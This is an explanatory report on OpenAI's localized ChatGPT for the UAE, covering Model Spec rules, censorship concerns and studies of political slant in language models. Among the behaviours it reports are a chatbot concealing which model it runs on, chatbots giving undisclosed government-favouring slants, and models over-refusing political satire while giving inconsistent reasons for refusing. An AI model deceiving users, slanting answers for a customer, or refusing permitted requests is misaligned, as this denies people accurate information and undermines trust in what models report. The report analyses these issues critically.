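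OpenAI's one working example of localization is in Estonia, where it is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI writes that it is exploring pilots with other countries but does not name them. The Estonian pilot offers little guidance on the UAE because OpenAI's description of it includes no speech restrictions. The pilot is also part of ChatGPT Edu, the edition for educational institutions, so it isn't covered by OpenAI's promises about balance, which apply only to products it offers directly to consumers.

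### Which rules apply to which product

The red-line principles fall into two groups. OpenAI applies the first to every deployment of its models, including those under OpenAI for Countries, as it confirmed in February. It commits to the second only in the products it offers directly to consumers. Customers who run ChatGPT for an organization or build their own applications on OpenAI's models can choose whether to follow the second group.

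| Principle | ChatGPT for consumers | An organization's ChatGPT, or an application built on OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| No use for violence, persecution or mass surveillance | Required | Required |
| No use for large-scale manipulation, or for eroding civic participation | Required | Required |
| Protection of users' privacy | Required | Required |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Required | Encouraged |
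| Openness about the important rules behind the model's behaviour | Required | Encouraged |
| Localization does not override rules such as objectivity | Required, except for legal compliance | Encouraged |

OpenAI's reason for the difference is that the consumer principles "may not make sense in all cases". This is sensible for most businesses, since a shop's chatbot has no duty to recommend a competitor and a mathematics tutor should sometimes withhold the answer. OpenAI also expects the market to keep its customers from restricting people too much, because people can leave a service they find too restrictive. That reasoning does not apply to a state, because someone who needs a building permit in Abu Dhabi cannot get it from another government.

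As another safeguard, OpenAI says people can always use its consumer products for a transparent experience. UAE residents do have this option, and it is probably the most useful protection in the scheme. However, the consumer product there is the global version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI plans to adapt to Emirati law. Residents would get a more honest chatbot, but its answers might still be incomplete.

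The column that applies to the UAE version depends on who offers it. The looser column applies if civil servants use it through a ministry's subscription, or if Inception42 builds it on OpenAI's models. It probably also applies to a chatbot on a ministry's public website, because the ministry, not OpenAI, would be offering it to the public. The stricter column would apply if OpenAI itself gave Emiratis a customized ChatGPT, as its 2025 programme envisaged.

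### Objectivity as a default

The Model Spec also ranks rules and instructions by authority, and when two of them conflict, the model should follow the higher one. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can set or change them, for example in a system message. Instructions from developers, the customers who build on the models, rank third, followed by those from users. Guidelines have the least authority, and a model may depart from them when the context alone suggests it should.

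OpenAI treats objectivity as a user-level default, which any developer or user can replace with an explicit instruction. Under this default, a model should describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly, give the best arguments for each, and weight the views by how widely they are accepted and how well the evidence supports them.

In one Model Spec example that comes very close to a political line, a developer tells the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. A user, who may not know about this instruction, asks whether the model believes in affirmative action. The model says no and argues that the policy is self-contradictory. OpenAI labels this answer compliant and says it generally gives developers broad latitude of this kind, though some forms of intentional deception violate its usage policies. The same reasoning would permit an Emirati ministry, as the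 developer, to build a chatbot that takes the government's side on the monarchy.

The ministry could also keep its instruction secret. Honesty is another user-level default, and in one of the Model Spec's examples of a correct response, a chatbot called Fred claims not to know which model it runs on because its developer wants to hide the answer. Under a root rule, models must keep hidden instructions private. They should not apply these instructions in a way that misleads the user, unless the instructions are explicitly marked as confidential. If a user asked a ministry's chatbot whether it had orders to favour the government, it should normally decline to answer, because OpenAI permits an outright lie about confidential instructions only as a last resort.

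In consumer ChatGPT, by contrast, the model must not let "third-party customization" introduce biases or omissions that could undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. The UAE government and G42 would both be third parties, so neither could order a political line for consumer ChatGPT.

The rule about disclosing legal omissions is even stricter. It is a system rule that a ministry could not switch off, and it covers local deployments without distinguishing between consumers and organizations. A ministry's chatbot must tell the user when it leaves out a subject because the law requires it. The rule does not apply if the ministry merely prefers not to discuss the subject, so a ministry could avoid the disclosure by giving its preference, rather than the law, as the reason.

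Later versions of the Model Spec do not seem to have changed this. The version of 18 December 2025 added principles for users under 18. A copy of its opening part on CSDN, a Chinese site for software developers, has the same red-line principles as the October version, with the same exception for legal compliance. The release notes for OpenAI's update of 18 August 2026 mainly cover teenagers, false premises in users' questions and how models describe their own abilities. They also mention "a few other small changes" but nothing about localization, so the October wording has probably survived.

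### System messages and training

OpenAI made its firmest commitment on objectivity in March 2026, when it wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it would "never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity" in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

This commitment has two gaps that matter for the UAE. It covers only OpenAI's own products, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that a ministry runs. It also covers only system messages, while The Decoder, summarizing Albergotti's report, described the UAE version as a fine-tuned model. OpenAI could train a slant into the model without using a system message, which would not break the commitment as written.

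The rest of OpenAI's explanation makes it unlikely that the company left the second gap on purpose. OpenAI writes that it trains its models to follow the Model Spec and treats it as "a serious bug" when training teaches them something inconsistent with it. It also says that objectivity should give way only to explicit instructions, because an instruction keeps the change of stance visible, at least to whoever gave it, and prevents the model from drifting. A trained slant involves no instruction, so a model with such a slant would violate the default of objectivity wherever it ran, including in a ministry.

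On a strict reading, a ministry may instruct its chatbot to present the government's view, but OpenAI may not quietly train the same tendency into the model. This is stricter than the March commitment alone suggests. OpenAI has not said this explicitly, though it could extend the commitment from system messages to training by adding one sentence.

The Model Spec describes how a model should behave, not how the whole product around it should work. If G42 put a filter between the model and the public, the filter could delete sentences from answers that were complete and objective when the model wrote them. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. It usually writes the rules up to three months ahead of what the models can do, and training never covers every situation. A single slanted answer from the UAE version would therefore not be enough to tell whether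 the cause was a deliberate political line or an ordinary fault.

### One question and three answers

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that someone in the UAE asks a chatbot why the country has no political parties. The three answers below are illustrations written for this purpose, and no model produced them. A full answer might be:

> The UAE does not allow political parties. Its seven hereditary rulers choose the president from among themselves. A limited electorate chooses half the members of the Federal National Council, which can only advise. Supporters of the system argue that consultation between rulers and citizens suits local tradition, and that parties would divide the country along tribal or religious lines. Critics reply that the ban protects the rulers from competition. In 2013 a court convicted 69 people of plotting to overthrow the government.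 They had links to al-Islah, an Islamist group that sought political reform. Human rights groups called the trial unfair.

With a disclosed omission, it might become:

> The UAE does not allow political parties. Its seven hereditary rulers choose the president from among themselves. A limited electorate chooses half the members of the Federal National Council, which can only advise. Supporters of the system argue that consultation between rulers and citizens suits local tradition, and that parties would divide the country along tribal or religious lines. This answer leaves out criticism of the political system and information about related trials, because UAE law restricts such content.

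With an undisclosed slant, it might be:

> The UAE has its own tradition of political participation. Citizens can raise concerns directly with leaders at a gathering called the majlis, and the Federal National Council gives them a further voice. Many Emiratis feel that this approach has spared the country the divisions that party politics has brought to some of its neighbours, and has helped make it one of the most stable and prosperous states in the region.

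OpenAI wants its models to give the full answer by default. In the Model Spec's example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, and OpenAI counts both a refusal and a pleasant history that omits the massacre as violations. Consumer ChatGPT in the UAE may give the full answer about parties unless Emirati law prohibits some of it. The sentences about the trial are probably the riskiest, since they are true but reflect badly on the state. A ministry's chatbot may also give the full answer if the ministry has not told it otherwise.

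Consumer ChatGPT may give the answer with the notice only where the law requires the omission. If OpenAI left out the trial because an official had complained, and no law prohibited mentioning it, the company would break its own rule. The person asking can learn from the notice that there are critics and that there were trials, which is enough to search for elsewhere. A ministry's chatbot must include the notice when the law is the reason for the omission, but the ministry can have it removed when the reason is its own preference.

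The slanted answer is harder to fault sentence by sentence, because the majlis and the council do exist and the country is stable and prosperous. But someone who read only this would not learn that political parties are illegal, which is the main part of the answer. In consumer ChatGPT, the slanted answer would break the promise about the balance of facts. If OpenAI wrote it into a system message, it would also break the March commitment. The exception for legal compliance would not cover it, because users must be given a notice when something is left out for legal reasons.

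A ministry's chatbot could give the slanted answer without breaking the rules on objectivity, as long as the ministry had explicitly instructed it to and was not leaving out the ban and the trial for legal reasons. The precedent is OpenAI's affirmative action example. The ministry's case is weaker, though, because its answer about the majlis has the tone of an encyclopedia and gives readers no reason to discount it, whereas the chatbot in OpenAI's example openly argues for one side.

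### Would the rules on manipulation stop it?

OpenAI would probably object that the principles it applies everywhere would still rule out the slanted answer. The company forbids using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes. No customer, including a government, can opt out of these rules. Hiding a ban on political parties from the people who live under it seems to fall under all three prohibitions.

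Other parts of the Model Spec support this reply. When OpenAI explains what it means by steering a user, it lists concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasizing or omitting viewpoints, which are the methods of the slanted answer. In a section with root authority, it also tells models not to censor topics in a way that, at scale, "may shut out some viewpoints from public life". OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages in bulk.

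However, OpenAI defines these ideas more narrowly where it goes into detail. Its passage on steering forbids a model to pursue an agenda "of its own", and a ministry's agenda is not the model's own. Its specific rule on political manipulation concerns content aimed at particular people or groups, such as a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities, but permits a persuasive speech for a candidate if it addresses a broad audience. The slanted answer would be the same for everyone who asked, so it would not count as targeted. OpenAI does not define "scaled" manipulation, so it is unclear whether the answer would qualify.

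The civic participation test is especially hard to apply to the UAE. A chatbot that gave voters the wrong date for a Federal National Council election would clearly fail it. It is less clear that a flattering account of the political system erodes participation when the law already prevents most of it. OpenAI could answer that discussing how a country is governed is also a form of civic participation. That interpretation would be reasonable, but it would put the company in conflict with several articles of Emirati law, and OpenAI has published nothing that shows it has adopted this view.

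Whether the principle against large-scale manipulation applies to a chatbot should depend partly on how many people it reaches. An assistant for a few hundred officials would hardly count as large-scale manipulation, especially if they use it to check import documents. A chatbot on every ministry's website, or in every school, would fit that description much better. The principle is therefore strongest where a political line could do the most harm, which counts in OpenAI's favour.

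But OpenAI would have to apply the principle itself. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing a slant, because a government chatbot may run on machines in Abu Dhabi, behind a login, with instructions its operator has marked confidential. OpenAI would be judging a customer whose national security adviser chairs one of OpenAI's investors. It could make that judgement easier by requiring objectivity, which it now only encourages, in any chatbot that a government offers to the public.

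## Why human rights advocates object

Human rights advocates object to this kind of deal mainly because the customer is the Emirati government. The country's courts have given people long prison sentences for what they wrote online. Advocates doubt that an American company can adapt a chatbot to such a government's wishes without helping it suppress criticism. They have strong evidence about the government but much less about the UAE version of ChatGPT, and few of them have written about it.

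### Who has criticised what

Human Rights Watch, Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and the Beirut-based digital rights group SMEX all track censorship in the region. Neither they nor any member of Congress appears to have responded publicly to Semafor's report, which quoted no rights groups. The clearest comment on the UAE version came from a news site, The Decoder.

The objection therefore has to be pieced together from criticism of related projects. The fullest statement is Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* (2026), by researchers at Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries on political rights and internet freedom. It covers sovereign AI in many countries and mentions the UAE's data centre project of May 2025. The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* (2025) is about OpenAI for Countries and Stargate UAE. Neither article discusses the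 tuned ChatGPT.

In August 2025 one critic, an unnamed political adviser quoted in MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism*, said that any restriction on free speech in the UAE "would also apply to OpenAI". Six months later Albergotti reported that OpenAI planned to adapt the global version of ChatGPT to Emirati law, as the adviser had partly anticipated.

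### Culture as a pretext

The Freedom House researchers think it is sensible for AI systems to reflect local culture, but they worry that some governments will use culture as an excuse to hide criticism, because officials can always call it foreign to the nation's values. They note in Just Security that China and Vietnam already require chatbots, including those of foreign companies, to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects.

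Their example from Thailand is closer to the UAE, since Thai law also protects the monarchy from criticism. In early 2025 a Thai government agency released Pathumma, a language model meant to "understand Thai context and culture". The researchers expect Thai speech restrictions to carry over into such systems. This is reasonable, but they cite no test of how Pathumma answers questions about the king.

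Human rights advocates cite an experiment on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. In November 2025 Gazzetta, a research lab that works on independent media, found that DeepSeek had more information about labour organizing in China than ChatGPT or Google's Gemini but suppressed the subject more aggressively. A model can therefore have detailed information about a country and still withhold it from users. Even if the UAE version speaks excellent Emirati Arabic, that won't show how openly it discusses politics.

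The Preamble comes closest to showing how a cultural argument might be used in the UAE. It reports that executives on the Stargate project described building Arabic data sets for public sector organizations while leaving out "culturally or religiously sensitive" material and removing "skewed biases". It doesn't name the executives, and their words could refer to pornography as easily as political dissent. Leaving material out of new training data also wouldn't erase what ChatGPT has already learned. But nobody in the account says who decides what is sensitive, which is what critics care about most.

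One rough way to tell cultural adaptation from censorship is to ask who would complain if a feature were missing. Residents would be annoyed if a chatbot got Ramadan working hours or Emirati wedding customs wrong. An official might complain if it mentioned a political trial, but hardly any residents would.

The Freedom House researchers conclude that localization should "never be prioritized over human rights principles", particularly for governments with a history of digital repression. They want companies to investigate the risks first and to put rights ahead of the customer's preferences when the two conflict. They don't ask companies to boycott such governments, which would be a drastic demand because only 9.1 per cent of the world's internet users live in countries that Freedom House rates as free (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom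 Under Pressure*).

### "Democratic AI" for a monarchy

OpenAI made itself easy to criticise by promoting the programme as democratic and choosing the UAE as its first partner. Albergotti thinks AI companies avoid the grand statements about free speech and democracy that social media companies used to make. OpenAI is an exception, at least in how it promotes this programme, so critics can judge it by its own statements.

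Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told The Preamble that "you can't conflate governments and humans", because human rights belong to humans. Sovereign AI gives a state more control. Voters in a democracy can at least remove a government that misuses that control, but UAE residents gain control only as far as their rulers allow. Duffy concludes that a company serving a government that denies its people free expression is helping that government "consolidate control" over their rights.

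Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington, is less severe. She sees value in AI that serves ordinary people in their own languages, but thinks partnerships with states raise serious questions about how to protect rights against government demands. The Preamble suggests starting with public deliberation, as Taiwan did when its government convened citizens to help set rules for Uber. This would be hard to do honestly in the UAE, where a participant who criticised state policy could be breaking the law.

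One reply is that a government may choose the tone of its own staff tools. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the tuned version was for the government's use, and any ministry expects its press office to present its policies favourably. If the chatbot drafts speeches and letters, a political line is little more than a house style, and it is hard to see whose rights it violates.

This reply is weaker when officials use the chatbot to get information. A civil servant who asks whether a housing programme is working needs to know about its failures, and so do the people waiting for houses. The state also employs a large share of working Emirati citizens, so a tool for its staff could reach many citizens without being offered to the public. The reply also does not cover a chatbot for the public, because the government does not pay the public to speak for it.

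### Prison sentences for speech

Freedom House scores internet freedom from 0 to 100, with higher scores for freer countries. Its *United Arab Emirates* (2025) gives the country's latest score as 28, which is in the "Not Free" category. The organization paused its coverage of 34 countries in its 2026 edition, as Vesteinsson (2026) notes in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*. In late November 2026, its UAE profile still showed the 2025 figures, which predate the arrests of 2026.

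The country gets full marks on the index for internet infrastructure, but none for freedom from self-censorship, state surveillance or punishment for online activity. Its mark for punishment fell from 2 to 0 because of a mass trial. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld 15-year sentences against five human rights defenders, including Ahmed Mansoor, who had been in detention since 2017, and the academic Nasser bin Ghaith. Prosecutors had accused them of supporting a terrorist organization through their online writing.

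Freedom House also describes two cases that ended in pardons. In July 2024 a court gave long prison terms to 57 Bangladeshis over protests in Abu Dhabi against Bangladesh's government, in part for sharing information about the protests online. The president pardoned them that September, and the authorities began deporting them. In January 2025 Lebanon extradited the Egyptian poet Abdulrahman Yusuf al-Qaradawi to the UAE, reportedly because of a video in which he criticised the Egyptian, Emirati and Saudi governments. The UAE held him in secret for months. The president has since pardoned and freed him, according to *Poet Abdulrahman Yusuf Al-Qaradawi released by presidential pardon* (Stockwood, 2026).

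These pardons spared people years in prison, but they also show how much depends on the president personally, which makes the law hard for a company to interpret. Other critics have not been spared detention. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch reported that the UAE had held the commentator Samuel Peter Oyay for a year without charge.

The war with Iran led to many more arrests in the UAE. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at the UAE, and people there filmed them. The Irish Times' *British tourist among 20 charged in Dubai over videos* (12 March 2026) reported that 20 people, including a 60-year-old British man, had been charged under the cybercrime law. The authorities accused him of spreading "rumours or provocative propaganda", which carries up to two years in prison, according to Middle East Eye's *British tourist faces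 Dubai prison sentence allegedly filming Iranian missiles*.

The number of arrests soon passed 80. The attorney-general, Hamad Al Shamsi, sent 35 people for expedited trial, and Abu Dhabi police detained another 45, International Business Times UK reported in *UAE Arrests 80 People for Sharing Iran War Videos on Social Media*. Some of the accused had shared fabricated footage of explosions, but others had posted authentic videos of missile interceptions, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE arrests over misleading posts*. Coverage of these arrests does not give the verdicts.

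Al Shamsi defended the prosecutions in a statement quoted in SOFX's *UAE and Gulf states arrest dozens over social media posts*. He said such clips could harm public security "whether real or fabricated", because they might reveal the country's defences or "undermine confidence in the competent authorities". The first reason is good, and democracies at war also restrict footage of air defences. The second would justify suppressing almost any bad news about the government.

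Detained in Dubai, a group that campaigns for foreigners arrested in the UAE, reported in late March that the country had jailed dozens of Britons over posts about the war (Middle East Eye's *UAE arrests dozens of British citizens over online posts during Iran war*). Amnesty International's *Gulf states* (2026) put wartime arrests for expression at more than 1,000 by May, but that figure covers the whole Gulf. *Criminalizing Truth* (2026), from the Committee to Protect Journalists, describes laws like the UAE's in Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, with penalties of up to five years in prison for resharing "rumors" in Qatar, or ten in wartime.

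Enforcement also extends beyond war and political dissidents. Al Amir's *UAE takes legal action against woman over social media post* describes a resident who faced legal action and lost her advertising permit for three months over content that the authorities considered insulting to Emirati women and national values.

These cases show how the authorities use laws that OpenAI has said it will follow, though none involved a question to a chatbot. If a resident had asked ChatGPT in March 2026 which buildings had been hit, an accurate list might have been illegal for the same reasons as the footage.

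### G42 and surveillance

Advocates also distrust G42, which is helping to build the chatbot. The Freedom House researchers write in Just Security that G42 has "apparent ties" to makers of surveillance tools and spyware in the UAE and China. Members of Congress and the Biden administration examined the company over these ties. The researchers add that the Emirati government has long used such technology against human rights defenders. They don't name the makers or include a response from G42, and apparent ties would not show that G42 itself spied on anyone.

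In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on G42 over its alleged links to China. G42 denied the links and later told CSIS that it was scrapping its Chinese hardware. Neither response addresses surveillance by the Emirati state, which would not need Chinese equipment to read a chatbot's records. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations also told MEA Tech Watch that Chinese AI systems already used in Emirati surveillance would remain for years.

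A chatbot's records can reveal more than social media posts, because people ask it things they would never say in public. Someone might ask whether a relative's arrest was legal, or how to leave Islam. If a ministry's chatbot used a government login, each question could be tied to a name. OpenAI requires every deployment to protect privacy, but it has not said who could read the UAE version's records. Users who suspected that officials could read them would probably avoid sensitive questions, even if the chatbot had no political line.

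The Preamble supports its warning about AI and state control with a study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which found that unrest declined in cities that adopted AI surveillance. Because the study is about surveillance tools, it doesn't show that a chatbot has the same effect.

### What the standards ask of a company

When advocates say that OpenAI should put rights first, they usually mean that it should follow the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not legally binding, but they are the most widely accepted account of what companies owe the people their business affects. Under the principles, companies should respect human rights even where the government does not.

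The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) applies the principles, particularly Principles 23 and 19, to the makers of AI models. The board is an independent body that reviews the content decisions of Meta, the owner of Facebook. Under Principle 23, when local law conflicts with human rights, a company should "seek ways to honor" those rights. Under Principle 19, it should also address harm directly linked to it through a business relationship. OpenAI therefore could not hand all responsibility to G42 by letting G42 build the final product.

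The main standard for speech is article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting national security or a person's reputation. A narrow ban on filming air defences could pass this test. In the view of the UN committee that interprets the covenant, laws that penalize criticism of a government violate it, so the Emirati offences of insulting the state or mocking its institutions would fail.

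The UAE has never joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and can fairly say that it isn't bound by it. OpenAI has a weaker claim to that defense, because a company's responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights doesn't depend on which treaties its host country has ratified.

The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics founded in 2008, offers more practical guidance. Its members agree to ask governments for written demands with a legal basis, interpret those demands narrowly and challenge the ones that violate international standards. These rules work well for an order to delete a post but less well for a political line. An official could mention at a design meeting that the chatbot sounds too negative, without issuing a demand that the company could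 challenge or publish.

The Oversight Board's recommendations partly fill this gap. The board wants AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests at every stage, including fine-tuning, and to notify users when a law, a company policy, a formal request or "informal government pressure" has influenced an answer. OpenAI's rule on disclosing omissions covers only those made for legal reasons. Under the board's standard, users would have to be notified even if a ministry called its reason a preference rather than a legal requirement.

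OpenAI can reply that the global version remains available in the UAE. This reply has some merit, because the board considers it less harmful to restrict content only in the country whose law requires it than to remove the content everywhere, and OpenAI's plan is similar. But advocates object to the Emirati laws that would still limit ChatGPT's answers.

Some evidence also suggests that such restrictions are hard to keep within a country's borders. In March 2026 the board tested ten models from six companies, including two OpenAI models. Writing in English from Australia, it asked them for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places, which did not include the UAE. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about places that punish political criticism, such as Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14 per cent of requests about places such as Britain and Chile.

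Gemini 3 Pro, when asked for a flyer against the king of Thailand, cited Thai laws against insulting the monarchy, although those laws did not apply to the person asking. The board could not determine why the refusal rates differed. The cause might be the training data, general caution about protests in dangerous places, or deliberate restrictions, so the result does not prove that any government asked for restrictions.

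The test also raises a doubt about OpenAI's notices. Some models' refusals cited a policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models then wrote that kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The board warns that models' explanations of their own refusals are unreliable. A notice that Emirati law restricts an answer would therefore be more trustworthy if OpenAI's software added it by a fixed rule than if the model wrote it.

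### What an impact assessment would examine

The Freedom House researchers want governments that deploy AI to carry out a human rights impact assessment, and companies that work for them to be ready to do their own checks. In Just Security they describe an assessment with four parts. Applied to the UAE version, it might look like this:

- **Risks.** The assessors would go through the design and use of the chatbot and ask who will use it, which subjects it will avoid, whether anyone has requested a political line, and who can read the conversations.
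- **Comments from those affected.** These would include migrant workers, religious minorities and critics of the government, as well as the officials who will use the chatbot.
- **A plan to reduce the risks.** OpenAI could require objectivity in any version offered to the public, for example, or have conversations deleted after a short time.
- **A check on whether the plan worked.** Independent testers could ask the UAE version and the global version the same questions every few months and compare the answers.

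The second part would be the hardest, because someone in Abu Dhabi who told the assessors that the chatbot flattered the government might be committing an offence. OpenAI could instead interview Emiratis in exile and former residents, and let people inside the country comment anonymously. But it would hear too little from the people who use the chatbot every day.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a human rights impact assessment for the UAE, either for the tuned ChatGPT or for Stargate UAE. It may have carried one out privately, as companies often do before a sensitive deal. OpenAI could publish a short summary that leaves out commercial details but answers the questions Semafor's report raised about whether anyone asked the company for a political line and how it responded.

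## Why The Decoder calls AI models cultural products

On 7 February 2026, at the end of a short item about Semafor's report, The Decoder called AI models "cultural products as much as technical tools". Its comment on the UAE version applies to chatbots in general, whereas human rights advocates object to who the customer is. The Decoder argues that generated text reaches every part of society and that even small changes to a culture's narratives can have lasting effects. For that reason, it says, both China and the United States are trying to control their models' output to influence debate at home and spread their worldviews abroad.

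The Decoder makes these claims in one paragraph and cites no studies for them. The claim about reach is easy to accept in the UAE, where OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 extend to government, business and education. Experiments on persuasion are better evidence than studies of models for whether small changes last, because that depends on readers. The claim about China and the United States is partly about motives, which are usually hard to establish from laws and contracts, but the two countries' rules can be compared.

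The phrase "cultural products" also implies that a model has a culture before any government interferes with it. If the global version of ChatGPT already has a slant, the Emirati government would be replacing one slant with another, which sounds less serious than imposing a political line on a neutral tool.

### Whether any model is neutral

The broadest test of this is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers et al., 2024), by a team based mainly at Ghent University. The team asked 19 models from eight countries to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as each model supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, what the writer probably thought of the person. This method is fairly close to normal use, because people ask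 chatbots for descriptions far more often than they give them political questionnaires.

The researchers also tagged the figures with political positions, such as support for the European Union, and averaged each model's ratings for each of 61 tags. The averages differed mainly along one axis, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation. Google's Gemini was far towards the progressive end. Two models designed for Arabic, Saudi Arabia's Silma and G42's own Jais, were at the conservative extreme.

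OpenAI's partner in the UAE has therefore already built a model with an unusual outlook compared with the other 18. Models from Arab countries gave relatively low ratings to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. These ratings don't show that the models favour the Emirati monarchy, which the researchers did not examine separately. The Arab group also consisted of only two models, Jais and Silma.

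American models also differed from one another. Gemini was more favorable to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favorable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. OpenAI's model was closer to Grok than to Gemini.

The study's axis shows where models stand relative to one another but has no neutral point, a limit that matters for The Decoder's argument. If two models describe the same politician differently, at most one of them can be neutral, and the ratings can't show which, if either. Buyl and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for a neutral point. They draw on philosophers such as Chantal Mouffe, who prefers open competition between political views to any claim of neutrality, and say their results should not be read as accusing models of bias.

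The claim that AI models are cultural products goes further than the data, and it is easy to take too far. How much space to give a monarchy's supporters and critics is a matter of judgement, but whether the UAE allows political parties is a factual question that a chatbot from any culture can answer correctly.

Buyl and colleagues did not try to find out where the differences come from, because companies disclose too little about how they build their models. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, investigated that question with seven pairs of small open-weight models, each made up of a model fresh from pre-training and the same company's finished chat model. They described invented incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped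 the countries' roles and varied the wording, so that they would not mistake a preference for a role or phrasing for a preference for a country.

Most of the models showed little preference after pre-training. The clearest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from roughly neutral on China to favouring it by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction one would expect given its developer's home country, and the American and French models moved against China.

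With only seven pairs, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight, though the pattern is stronger when the size of the shifts is also counted. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China, and one Chinese model, Yi, moved the other way. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the earlier models may have had preferences that the multiple-choice questions did not reveal.

The two studies seem to disagree about Qwen. Buyl and colleagues found it more internationally minded than Baidu's model, which Bladon and Bent did not test. Buyl's team compared descriptions of politicians, while Bladon and Bent compared verdicts on invented incidents, and they used Qwen models of different sizes. A model's slant evidently depends in part on what researchers ask and which models they compare it with. Instructions to be fair may not remove the slant. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*,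 Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models conflicting national accounts of historical events and found that simple requests to avoid bias had little effect.

Post-training is also when OpenAI adapts its models to a country. Bladon and Bent could not tell whether any company had intended the shifts they measured, since training a model to be helpful or harmless can accidentally change its answers about a country. So even a consistent slant in the UAE version would not show that anyone had asked for it.

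### How state media gets into the answers

A government can also influence a chatbot without contacting the company that makes it. Developers collect much of their training text from the open web, where state media is free and plentiful. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) presents six studies of this influence, five of them about China.

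The researchers searched a public collection of training text for wording from more than 700,000 news articles that Chinese authorities had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the total, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and institutions, the share was almost 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread elsewhere. Commercial models, including OpenAI's, could complete between 3 and almost 10 per cent of distinctive phrases from the articles, which suggests that the models were trained on this text.

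To test the effect of such text, the researchers continued pre-training Llama 2, an open-weight model, on different kinds of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 per cent of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The original model called China autocratic, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democracy. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted state news also moved the answers in the government's favour, but less.

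The team then asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants compared translated answers without knowing the original language of each, and judged the one from Chinese more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose it about half the time. Real users' questions produced the same pattern.

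The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. In countries with little press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. This is a correlation, and people there may write more warmly about their governments for other reasons. The Llama experiment makes influence through training data more plausible, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

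Bladon and Bent found national preferences after post-training and hardly any before, which seems to contradict this. But they left out the subjects on which Chinese models are probably most partisan, such as Taiwan and Tiananmen, while Waight and colleagues asked mainly about leaders and institutions. A model could repeat official praise of a president without favouring either side in an invented border incident.

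None of the 37 countries is Arabic-speaking, because no Arab country is home to 70 per cent of Arabic speakers. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest where most of a language's speakers live in one country, so no Arab government should affect Arabic answers as much as China affects Chinese ones. But state media makes up far more of the Arabic web than of the Chinese web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that state outlets supplied 5.3 per cent of the Arabic pages in two large collections of training text, compared with 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages. Outlets without editorial independence supplied 83 per cent of the Arabic state-media pages.

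The UAE is prominent in this material for a country of its size. It ranked 12th in the world for state media pages in English, with about two million, and 13th for pages in other languages. Nearly all the English pages came from outlets under state control. But Arabic readers also get news from Qatari, Egyptian and other state media, and Arabic training data includes that news too. The governments behind those outlets have often disagreed with the UAE's.

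State media of all kinds made up only 0.19 per cent of the English web pages in 2025, but Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. They attribute the latest jump to independent publishers blocking the programs AI companies use to collect text. Some of the overall rise occurs because the researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, which counts the American broadcaster Voice of America as controlled throughout.

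Chatbots also search for material while they answer. Li and colleagues let four models search state media before answering questions about 251 disputed territories, and found that a country's outlets shifted the answers towards that country's claims. English-language articles, which governments aim at foreigners, had the strongest effect. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected. When the models searched the outlets of all rival claimants, their answers became more consistent across languages but no more accurate when checked against Wikipedia.

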